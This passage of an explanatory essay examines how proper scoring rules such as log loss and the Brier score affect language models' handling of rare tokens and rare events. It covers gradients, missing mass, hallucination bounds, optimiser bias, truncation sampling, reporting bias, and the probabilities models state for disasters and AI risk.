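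If two forecasts are both too uncertain, log loss ranks the less uncertain one ahead, so it does not reward uncertainty for its own sake. Machete also extends the results to numerical outcomes, where CRPS gives the same score to two forecasts whose errors are mirror images. Du's wide and narrow bell curves were wrong by the same factor, but their errors were not mirror images, so CRPS could rank the narrow one ahead.

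Machete recommends log loss for forecasts of drought in Britain, where an underestimate might leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, where an overestimate might cause panic buying. This advice is reasonable for modest errors. For very rare events, however, people often worry about errors of a factor of ten or a hundred, and the theorem gives no reason to expect log loss to favour the higher forecast when errors are that large.

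### Telling forecasts apart with limited data

Expected losses assume unlimited data, but comparisons of rare-event forecasts depend on a few occurrences. Serafini and colleagues consider a map divided into 10,000 cells. One forecaster gives each cell a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and another gives a third of that. The two forecasts predict about 10 and 3.3 earthquakes in total. Using confidence intervals, Serafini and colleagues find that both log loss and the Brier score support the higher forecast only if there are more than 12 earthquakes, and the lower one only if there are fewer than 2. If the higher forecast is right, the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%. Ten thousand observations are usually not enough to detect a threefold error, and switching between these two scores doesn't help.

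Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove an even more general limit for numerical outcomes. Under any proper score with finite expected values, a forecast can have a much heavier tail than the true distribution and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Their construction mixes a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Under log loss, a share of one in a million raises the expected loss by at most about a millionth of a nat, because every outcome keeps at least 99.9999% of its true probability. But the mixture overstates the chance of extreme outcomes by a factor that grows without limit as the outcomes become more extreme.

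*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) concludes that proper scores are no use for deciding whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) offers one way around this. It divides the largest observations by a high threshold taken from the data, then applies proper scores to only those observations to estimate how heavy the tail is. Tokens have no numerical size, so the method doesn't apply directly to text.

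### The push on each logit

During training, the gradient matters as well as the size of the loss. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each number in the network changes, and training adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, $q_v$ its probability, and $y$ the token that actually came next. Substituting the softmax into log loss gives

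$$-\ln q_y=\ln\sum_u e^{z_u}-z_y$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) differentiates this and gets $q_v-1$ for the realized token and $q_v$ for every other token. Training moves logits against the gradient, so it raises the realized token's logit in proportion to $1-q_y$ and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to $q_v$. These changes sum to zero. The update therefore affects every token's logit, even though the score depends only on the realized token's probability. If the model had given "Wednesday" 30% and "giraffe" 1% when the next word was "Thursday", training would lower the logit for "Wednesday" thirty times as much as the logit for "giraffe".

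The upward push on a realized token's logit also has a limit, which is 1, although the loss has none. A realized token with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats and gets a push of 0.99. One with a probability of 1 in a billion has a loss of 20.7 nats and gets a push of almost exactly 1, so training pushes both logits almost equally hard.

The Brier score, $B=\sum_v q_v^2-2q_y+1$, behaves very differently. By the chain rule, the upward push on the realized token's logit is

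$$2q_y\,(1-2q_y+\sum_v q_v^2)=2q_yB$$

Since $B$ is never more than 2, the push is at most $4q_y$, and it vanishes as the token's probability approaches zero. The earlier toy vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −5. Suppose the third token, with a probability of 0.07%, comes next:

| Token | Probability | Push under log loss | Push under Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | −0.731 | −0.183 |
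| Second | 27% | −0.269 | +0.181 |
| Third (realized) | 0.07% | +0.999 | +0.002 |

Under the Brier score, seeing the third token mainly makes the probabilities of the first two more equal and barely raises the probability of the third.

Under log loss, a rare token gets a strong upward push each time it appears, but it seldom appears. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare token's gradient into a "softmax background", the faint downward push at every position where the token doesn't appear, and "label hits", the strong upward pushes where it does. If a token has a one in a million chance of appearing and the model assigns it that probability, a million background pushes of a millionth each roughly cancel one hit. If the true probability is $p$ and the model assigns $q$, the average push is $p-q$. Under the Brier score with two outcomes,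 the average push is $4q(1-q)(p-q)$, and the extra factor $4q(1-q)$ is close to zero when $q$ is small.

That factor can make learning extremely slow. Suppose training adjusts only the event's logit, by exactly the size of the push after each trial. The event's true chance is 1 in 10,000, and the forecast starts at 1 in a million. Under log loss, the forecast takes about 46,000 trials on average to reach half the true probability. Under the Brier score, it takes about 2.6 billion. The same forecast minimizes expected loss under both scores, but a training run that uses the Brier score might end long before reaching it.

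Actual training is less extreme, since a network's weights affect many contexts at once and optimisers rescale the gradient. Adam, a standard optimiser, takes larger steps for weights that usually have small gradients. Glentis and colleagues trained a model with 130 million parameters using log loss and found that plain gradient descent ended with a loss over 60% higher than Adam's. Much of the gap arose because plain gradient descent took steps that were too small. Capping the largest gradients allowed larger steps, and with this change the gap was only about 2.3% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Glentis and colleagues didn't isolate the effect on rare tokens, but they cite earlier work in which rare tokens tended to remain under-trained. Evidently, the large gradients from log loss don't guarantee that a model learns rare tokens well.

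Rounding can also interfere with training. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that when a model is so confident in the correct token that standard software rounds its probability to 1, the upward push on that token becomes exactly zero. The tiny downward pushes on all the other tokens remain, so the pushes no longer cancel out.

### When hedging is the best forecast

Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident that an event's probability is 1 in a million but thinks there's a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. To minimize her expected log loss, she should forecast the average of the two, weighted by her confidence in each, which is about 1 in 10,000. She should do this even though she is 99% confident that this forecast is about a hundred times too high.

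It might seem that she hedges because she fears the unbounded penalty, but every strictly proper score has the same best forecast. If the event's probability is $p$, her expected loss is

$$p\,L_1+(1-p)\,L_0$$

where $L_1$ is her loss if the event happens and $L_0$ is her loss if it doesn't. Both depend on her forecast, but neither depends on $p$. Averaging over her beliefs about $p$ therefore just replaces $p$ with its mean. She is in the same position as someone who knows that the probability equals that mean, and a strictly proper score makes the honest forecast best for that person.

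Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, generalises this using Bregman divergences. For a strictly proper score, the Bregman divergence is the expected extra loss from reporting one distribution when another is true. It is the KL divergence for log loss and the squared distance for the Brier score. For any Bregman divergence, reporting the mean of an uncertain quantity minimises the average divergence from that quantity.

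Spreading probability over several outcomes isn't by itself evidence that log loss has made a model too cautious, since an ideal forecaster with the same information would spread it just as much under the Brier score. Similarly, if a network can't tell two contexts apart, its best shared forecast under any strictly proper score is the average of the two true probabilities, weighted by how often each context occurs.

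The choice of score starts to matter when the forecaster falls short of this ideal. A network may lack the capacity to get everything right and have to trade errors on common events against errors on rare ones, as in the example with the 50% event. The data may contain too few occurrences to correct a bad estimate, or training may stop while some probabilities are still changing. Neyman adds that log loss gives a forecaster more reason to put effort into working out whether a probability is very low or extremely low.

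Pretrained models don't seem to hedge too much on average. If a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, its average log loss equals the average entropy of its predictions. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compared the two over about two million tokens per model and found them equal at the end of pretraining for two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities of 45 models, which lowered the log loss by less than 0.34%. They caution that good calibration doesn't mean a model knows much, because a model that ignored the context and always predicted each word's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated.

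These checks would almost certainly miss errors about very rare tokens. If a token's true probability were 1 in a billion and a model gave it a hundredth of that, the gap between average loss and average entropy would be only 25 billionths of a nat.

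## What do models learn about things they have seen rarely or never?

Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 birds in a park: 10 sparrows, 5 pigeons, 2 robins, a heron, a kestrel and an owl. If she uses these proportions as her forecast for the next bird, she gives every other species a probability of zero, and her log loss will be infinite if the next bird is a magpie. Statisticians call the total true probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass. The standard estimate of it, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once, which here is 3 out of 20, or 15%.

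To see why this works, we can delete each record in turn and check whether its species still appears among the other 19. The heron, the kestrel and the owl don't, so 3 of the 20 records would have been of a species not seen in the others. In general, if species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected missing mass after $n$ observations is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, and the expected share of one-off observations is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The two are almost equal when $n$ is large.

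*Innovation* (2026) applies the definition to a training corpus, where the missing mass is the total probability of statements that the corpus doesn't contain. LeBrun and colleagues think the missing mass for whole sentences would stay above zero even with many orders of magnitude more text than developers have today.

The Good–Turing estimate gives only the total probability of unseen outcomes, so the birdwatcher can't use it to divide her 15% between magpies and penguins. Log loss doesn't determine the split either, as the Diet Coke example showed, and the training loss would be lowest if unseen outcomes got no probability at all. A language model has to rely on what it learned in related contexts.

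### Learning from related contexts

In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how much this depends on the network. They trained small models, all with log loss, on the same text several times over. One model was ordinary. Others also had a lookup table with a separate entry for each short sequence of tokens (apart from collisions), which made it easy to memorise what followed each sequence.

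Yu and colleagues then searched held-out text for novel continuations, meaning tokens that had never followed the same short context in training. These made up a larger share of the tokens that followed rare contexts. For two-token contexts, the share fell roughly as the context's frequency to the power −0.23, so a context had to appear about 20 times as often for the share to halve.

The lookup table got worse at predicting novel continuations as training repeated the text. Each repetition raised the logits of the continuations in the training text and lowered the rest. But the ordinary model got better. The average probability it gave to continuations found only in the held-out text rose from 1.3% to about 6%.

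To find out where the improvement came from, Yu and colleagues stopped scoring predictions in a random 2% of three-token contexts. In the ordinary model, the probability of the continuations that had followed those contexts in training still rose from 22% to 39%, almost matching the 41% in scored contexts. The model was learning about the unscored contexts from the others. With the table, the probability ended at 40% in unscored contexts but rose from 43% to 69% in scored ones.

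So models with the same loss and the same data can treat unseen outcomes in opposite ways. The experiments used eight-layer models, and most runs used a single random seed. Large-scale pretraining also rarely repeats its data, so the harm from repetition is probably much smaller there.

### Facts without a pattern

A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from related contexts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

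"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. By the Good–Turing estimate, a new birthday fact drawn from the same distribution has about a 20% chance of being missing from the training data. A model that matches the overall distribution also has to give some probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, but it can't tell each person's right date from the 364 wrong ones.

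The general version of the argument compares writing with classifying. Any language model can serve as a classifier of true and false statements, by accepting those whose probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where the misclassification rate is measured on an even mix of true and false statements, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays the middle term is only about 1/364. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the misclassification rate is high, so a well-calibrated model must often be wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) cites strong evidence that base models are typically well calibrated on the next token, though $\delta$ is a different and coarser measure.

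A model that only repeated accurate training documents word for word would make no errors. But it would give zero probability to every true statement missing from them, so its expected log loss would be infinite. This penalty pushes models away from pure repetition, but it isn't why they guess. Someone with no information about a birthday should spread her forecast over the whole year under any strictly proper score, and log loss doesn't appear in Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

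The theorem behind the 20% figure uses facts seen once only to estimate how many facts were never seen. It doesn't imply that models can't learn a fact from one appearance, or establish how many appearances they need. That number presumably depends on the size of the model and how the documents phrase the fact.

### Common tokens come first

The evidence is better on how frequency affects the learning of individual tokens. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a model with 124 million parameters five times and followed its predictions of a million held-out tokens. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens it wrote were "the", commas or full stops. At around 1,000 steps, its predictions were closest to plain word frequencies, so it gave a rare word roughly the same small probability whether or not the word fit the context. Its predictions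 then came to resemble the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five.

Frequent tokens reached a lower loss, reached it earlier and were less likely to be forgotten, meaning that their loss later rose again. How well the preceding four tokens predicted the next one affected forgetting even more than frequency did. Of the 122 cases in which one of the least predictable tokens seemed to be learned very early, 96% involved almost no learning, since predictions never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

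The order of learning doesn't seem to depend on the kind of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression in three architectures and in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) also reports that models learn rare tokens substantially later than common ones, so if a developer stops training early, the tokens the model hasn't yet learned will mostly be rare ones.

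The average loss can improve while predictions of rare words get worse. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared vocabularies of different sizes in a model with 85 million parameters. Larger vocabularies lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the rarest 20,000. The total loss still fell because the frequent words make up so much of the text.

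### Rare sentences in an artificial language

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to check whether a model's estimate is too low. In 2022, LeBrun and colleagues got around this by training a language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. In this language, "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and a sentence about fisheries during a global financial crisis has a probability of about 1 in $10^{18}$.

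They then trained new models on a million sentences from the artificial language and tested them on 500,000 others. The models gave most test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. A medium-sized model learned almost exactly the right probabilities for its training sentences, including the rare ones, but not for the test sentences. In another experiment, models saw 30 million sentences without repetition. Their errors shrank at first and then levelled off.

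Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over sentences drawn from the true distribution $P$ is minus the KL divergence, which is negative for any imperfect model. Length may also explain part of the pattern, because longer sentences tend to be less probable and small errors on each token add up. The underestimation itself is less informative than where the missing probability went.

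That probability went to garbled text rather than to the most common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and the models gave the results too much probability. The researchers concluded that the models spread probability too evenly over possible sequences. Log loss penalises this kind of error only indirectly, as the formula for KL divergence showed.

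The models were small by current standards, starting at about 110 million parameters, and there doesn't seem to be a direct replication at today's scale. LeBrun and colleagues suspect that their artificial language had less structure than a real one, and they acknowledge that this difference could have affected the results. They still expected a real language to be harder to learn, partly because their models had the same design as the one that generated the data.

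*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a related result in models that generate graphs, such as molecular structures, as sequences of tokens. On one dataset, the correlation between patterns' frequency rankings in the training data and in the output was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. Some rare patterns never appeared in the output, though a finite sample from a perfect model would miss some too.

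### When the optimiser causes the error

Some rare tokens may get too little probability because of the optimiser rather than log loss. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small model on data from a known distribution using Adam and two related optimisers. Tokens that appeared in fewer than one batch in 20 received roughly a tenth of their true probability.

The size of the error depends on $\beta_2$. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, and $\beta_2$ controls how far back that average reaches, which is about 20 steps at 0.95. During the long stretches without a rare token, the average shrinks and Adam magnifies the faint downward pushes on the token's logit. When the token does appear, its strong upward push inflates the average, which limits the size of the step. The upward and downward pushes would cancel under plain gradient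 descent, but not after this rescaling. At a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the error was too small to measure. Larger batches should also reduce it, because each token would appear in more of them.

Rare tokens also influence training less when they appear in the context. The network represents each input token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. *TIDE* (2026) derives a bound on how much gradient a rare token's embedding receives. With the frequencies and batch size in its example, a token that appears about once in 120 million tokens gets at most around 1/7,000 of the squared gradient of one that appears once in 120. This assumes that the gradients are about the same size whenever either token appears.

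### Giving rare tokens more weight

Developers can try to correct the imbalance by changing the loss. The best-known attempt, focal loss, comes from computer vision:

$$-(1-q)^\gamma\ln q$$

Here $q$ is the probability given to the realized token. When $\gamma$ is zero, this is log loss. A positive $\gamma$ gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Focal loss is local, so by Bernardo's theorem it can't also be strictly proper for three or more outcomes. The distortion is large for rare events. If a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the forecast with the lowest expected focal loss at $\gamma=1$ is about 0.7%, roughly 70 times too high.

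Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *InfoEntropy Loss to Mitigate Bias of Learning Difficulties for Generative Language Models*, tested focal loss and an alternative in pretraining. They had observed that the existing model LLaMA had a perplexity of about 4 on the common tokens that make up 80% of a large text collection and about 16 on the rarest tokens, which make up 5%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better.) Their alternative multiplies log loss by $(1+H)^\gamma$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's forecast, which gives more weight to contexts where the model is uncertain.

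They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens. The largest had 6.7 billion parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, its average accuracy on common-sense questions was 58.7% after training with log loss, 58.5% with focal loss and 59.7% with the new loss, a modest gain. The new loss noticeably lowered perplexity on rare tokens but raised it very slightly on common ones. Overall perplexity rose slightly, from 5.47 to 5.49, although more extreme weighting made it much worse.

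The entropy factor depends on the forecast, not on which token came next. If the training software treats the factor as a constant when computing gradients, forecasting the true probabilities still minimizes the expected loss in every context. If the gradients also include the factor's own dependence on the forecast, the loss favours overconfidence. At $\gamma=1$, a word with a true probability of 10% in a two-way choice would get only about 6%. A loss meant to help with difficult tokens could then make a model underestimate rare ones.

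Another approach fixes the weights in advance. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) bases them on TF-IDF, a standard measure from document search that is higher for words concentrated in few documents. *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025) similarly blanks out rare tokens more often when training models that learn by filling in blanks.

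Any weight that depends on the realized token distorts the forecast, as multiplying the loss on disasters by ten did. If each outcome $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$, the best forecast is proportional to $w_ip_i$, so a developer can remove the distortion by dividing out the weights after training. The extra weight on rare tokens would still have made the network use more of its capacity for them.

*Stop Jostling* (2026) instead proposes to stop lowering a token's logit once its probability is below a threshold. Models do worse in languages with little text online because log loss lowers the logits of those languages' tokens at almost every position in the training data. The threshold protects these rare tokens, but irrelevant tokens also keep more probability than they should, and perplexity rises. *Stop Jostling* points out that the usual sampling methods discard this unreliable tail of low-probability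 tokens anyway.

### How rare tokens affect long texts

Errors in the tail matter more when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' predictions while generating text with the models' log loss on human text. In the checks on OLMo 2 and Pythia, entropy and log loss were equal when the models read human text, but in the base models that Cao and colleagues tested, entropy rose as the output got longer.

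Their explanation begins with a deliberately simple model that counts tokens in its training data and samples from them. If it ever produces a token it has seen only once, it derails and its output becomes much more random. The risk at each step is the share of one-off tokens in the training data, which is the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass. Suppose the token of rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, as in Zipf's law. For $\alpha$ above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, the expected share after $m$ tokens of training is approximately

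$$C_\alpha\,m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

where $C_\alpha$ is a constant. A rough derivation takes two steps. Tokens seen once are mostly those with a probability near $1/m$, which have ranks around $m^{1/\alpha}$, so there are about that many of them. Dividing by $m$ gives their share of the data. The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the more slowly extra data helps:

| $\alpha$ | Exponent of $m$ | Data needed to halve the share |
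|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | −0.20 | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | −0.09 | 2,048 times as much |

Cao and colleagues then measured real models from four families, with sizes from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The gap between entropy and log loss changed with model size as follows:

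| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Older families | Newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The older families are Llama 2 and Pythia, and the newer ones are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. As predicted, larger models were much better calibrated on code but only slightly better, if at all, on ordinary text. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The prediction for Wikipedia shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula doesn't hold when $\alpha$ is below 1.

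Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to establish the link with $\alpha$. The comparison also assumes that the amount of data and the number of parameters grow together, because the predicted exponents are for data and the measured ones are for parameters. And code differs from prose in many ways besides its word frequencies.

Modern assistants can write long, coherent texts despite this. One reason is instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Cao and colleagues found that it lowers entropy but raises log loss on human text. In the largest models, it lowered entropy too far, to below log loss. Sampling at a temperature below 1, which means dividing the logits by that number before the softmax, has a similar effect.

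The trade-off may not be inevitable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could calibrate a model's entropy without raising log loss if it could accurately predict the entropy of the rest of the text after each possible token. But the procedure isn't practical, because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

### Why developers cut off the tail

A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so even absurd tokens keep some probability, and a large vocabulary can contain many of them. If 50,000 absurd tokens each had a probability of 1 in 10 million, their combined probability would be 0.5%. A text of 500 tokens would then have a 92% chance of containing at least one.

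The last layer of the network can also limit which probabilities the model can output, because it computes every logit from the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the context. Consider a toy model with three tokens in which the hidden state is a single number $h$ and the logits are $h$, 0 and $-h$. If writers use the first and third tokens equally often in some context and never use the second, the model's log loss is lowest at $h=0$, which gives each token a probability of one third. If writers always use the second token, the log loss is again lowest at $h=0$. The model therefore gives the same output in both situations, and in the first it gives a third of its probability to a token that never occurs.

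A real model's hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but its vocabulary is larger still. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains the general limit, called the softmax bottleneck. A model's log probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every token and a column for every context. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers, the table's rank is at most $d+1$, which means that every column is a weighted sum of the same $d+1$ columns. If the table of true log probabilities has a higher rank, the model must get some probabilities wrong. Training on log loss tends to put these errors where they raise the average loss least, and rare tokens are an obvious place.

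Developers deal with the tail by truncation, discarding improbable tokens before sampling, as nucleus sampling does. Finlayson and colleagues prove that discarding tokens at or below a probability threshold removes every impossible token if there is a limit on how much the model underestimates any token's probability. Suppose the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. The possible tokens then hold at least 95% of the model's probability, so an impossible one can have at most 5%. Discarding every token at or below 5% therefore leaves only possible ones. In general, if the model underestimates log probabilities by at most $\delta$, the threshold is $1-e^{-\delta}$.

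The condition is hard to meet, because if the model underestimates even one token's probability a hundredfold, however rare the token, the guarantee requires a threshold of 99%. Developers use far lower thresholds, which work in practice without the guarantee but discard many tokens that people use. Finlayson and colleagues developed a method that takes the softmax bottleneck into account, which lets it keep some plausible tokens while rejecting implausible ones that the model rates as more probable. In their tests, it did better than ordinary thresholds on fairly predictable writing.

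About a dozen truncation methods are now in use. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, show that nearly all of them sort tokens by probability and keep the top of the list, differing only in where they cut. In one test, they applied two common methods to the same model and maths problems, matching the random draws so that each pair of texts stayed identical until the different cut-offs led to different tokens. Within 1,024 tokens, 93.5% of the pairs had diverged. However, accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points in the eight comparisons where they measured it.

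The truncation cutoff therefore has a large effect on wording but little effect on whether answers to maths or science questions are right. It may matter much more for rare outputs, which barely affect accuracy on such questions. Truncation also makes the sampled distribution a poor forecast of human text, because the distribution's log loss is infinite if a person writes even one word that the sampler would have discarded.

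## Does a model trained on text learn how likely catastrophes are?

Even a model that predicted every token as well as possible, including the rarest, would have learned only how often people write about disasters, which can differ greatly from how often disasters happen.

Suppose a serious earthquake strikes a region on 1 day in 10,000, and people publish 1,000 times as many reports about the region's earthquake activity on that day as on a quiet one. If $p$ is the chance of an earthquake on a given day and $k$ is the ratio of reports, the share of reports that describe an earthquake is

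$$\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}$$

The share here is 9.1%, so a model completing such a report should give an earthquake a 9.1% chance, about 900 times the daily risk. Switching from log loss to the Brier score wouldn't help, because 9.1% is the best forecast of the text under any strictly proper score. To recover the daily risk, the model would also need to learn $k$, but people seldom record how many days passed without a story.

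### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme described this problem, known as reporting bias, in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared news coverage with deaths for 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023, using articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, about 1 in 150,000 of the deaths. Its share of New York Times coverage, roughly an eighth, was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. For homicide, the ratio was 43.

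Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the news doesn't report each day's deaths. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) makes the more general point that people leave out what they expect others to know already and discuss unusual events at length. Likely events are therefore underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented, which may be one reason language models have trouble telling them apart.

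Reporting bias can also make a risk look too small. Near misses between planes rarely get as much coverage as collisions, although they are evidence about how often collisions will happen. For a type of disaster that hasn't happened yet, near misses may be most of the available evidence.

### Log loss and harm

Log loss has no term for harm. A token that the model gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 nats to the loss whether it is part of a flood's death toll or the colour of a sofa. Log loss is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears. If a report says that an earthquake killed "thousands", probability on "hundreds" lowers the loss no more than probability on "nobody".

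An event's influence on training depends largely on how much people write about it. A famine that killed 100,000 people but got one paragraph adds less to the total loss than a celebrity divorce that filled a thousand articles. Developers could give text about disasters more weight, but weights that depend on which outcome occurred would distort the model's forecasts, as explained earlier.

Reporting bias increases the amount of text about dramatic events, which gives them extra weight in training. The extra text helps a model learn what these events are like, but makes it harder to learn how often they happen.

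### Describing a disaster and knowing its probability

A model can learn from articles about plane crashes which faults cause crashes and how investigators reconstruct the last minutes of a flight. The ratio $k$ wouldn't distort these details if every crash got the same coverage, because it would multiply all crashes equally, but deadlier crashes tend to get more coverage. If half of all crashes were fatal and a fatal crash got ten times as many articles, 91% of the articles would describe a fatal one. A model could then explain crashes expertly while overstating how often they are fatal, and it would learn little from these articles about how many flights land safely.

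Accident statistics and mortality tables state the rates of well-measured risks, so a model doesn't have to infer those rates from the number of stories. Some evidence suggests that large models can also correct for reporting bias in simpler cases. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers often leave out. Earlier studies had found that small models amplified the bias, but the results for GPT-3 and PaLM, very large models at the time, suggested that scale can overcome some of it. Colours are an easier case than catastrophes, though, because picture books and shopping catalogues give the colours of everyday objects.

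Much of what people write about risk is guesswork, and the guesses are biased. *CogBias* (2026) cites research from 1982 in which people overestimated memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides. A model that learned probabilities from such guesses would learn the overestimates.

### The probabilities that models state

Human extinction has never happened, so no document can record its frequency, and a model has only arguments and opinions to learn from. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk took the question word for word from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

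The models' median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. Kauk averaged five runs for each model, which narrows the spread, but the reported variation between runs is much too small to explain why the models' range is so much narrower than the researchers'.

Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect training data, including published polls, and choices made in fine-tuning, rather than independent judgment. The models referred to surveys, experts or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. But their answers didn't match the spread of published opinion, which would have had some models answering 0% and others 70%. More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model gave 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Kauk considers whether the more capable models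 might be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, and finds that the data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't judge from the study whether 10% is too high or too low.

When a model states a probability, it generates the number as text, and some numbers are much more common in text than others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the most probable tokens at the point where two open models rated their confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. Multiples of five held 92% of the probability in one model and 94% in the other. On a scale from 0 to 20, the figures fell to 67% and 70%, although multiples of five make up about the same share of both scales. The paper links the preference to how often round numbers appear in pretraining text, but its evidence is a correlation. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding that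 stated confidence was mostly a multiple of five and mostly between 80% and 100%.

Rounding to the nearest five percentage points barely affects a forecast of 62%. But for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the nearest options are 0%, which gives an infinite log loss if the event happens, and 5%, which is fifty times too high. Kauk's prompt avoided part of this problem by asking for a number between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as needed.

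Evidence conflicts on whether models' forecasts also drift towards 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that they do, and suspect that fine-tuning is the cause. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then forecast 97% for the month "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Some caution was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month, but the model had already allowed for major competitions before it subtracted the last percentage point.

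To correct for the drift, Alur and colleagues multiplied each forecast's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $\sqrt3$, which pushes every probability away from 50%. The average Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to a different set of forecasts, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Both studies corrected the average of several forecasts. Averaging can itself pull forecasts towards the middle, so even the improvement isn't clear evidence that individual forecasts are too close to 50%.

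The correction cuts a forecast of 3% to 0.24%, and a forecast of 1% to 0.035%. Changes this small in absolute terms barely affect the Brier score, and most of the improvement that Alur and colleagues found came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Their result therefore gives little reason to think that a model's 1% should be 1 in 3,000.

### Calibration below 10%

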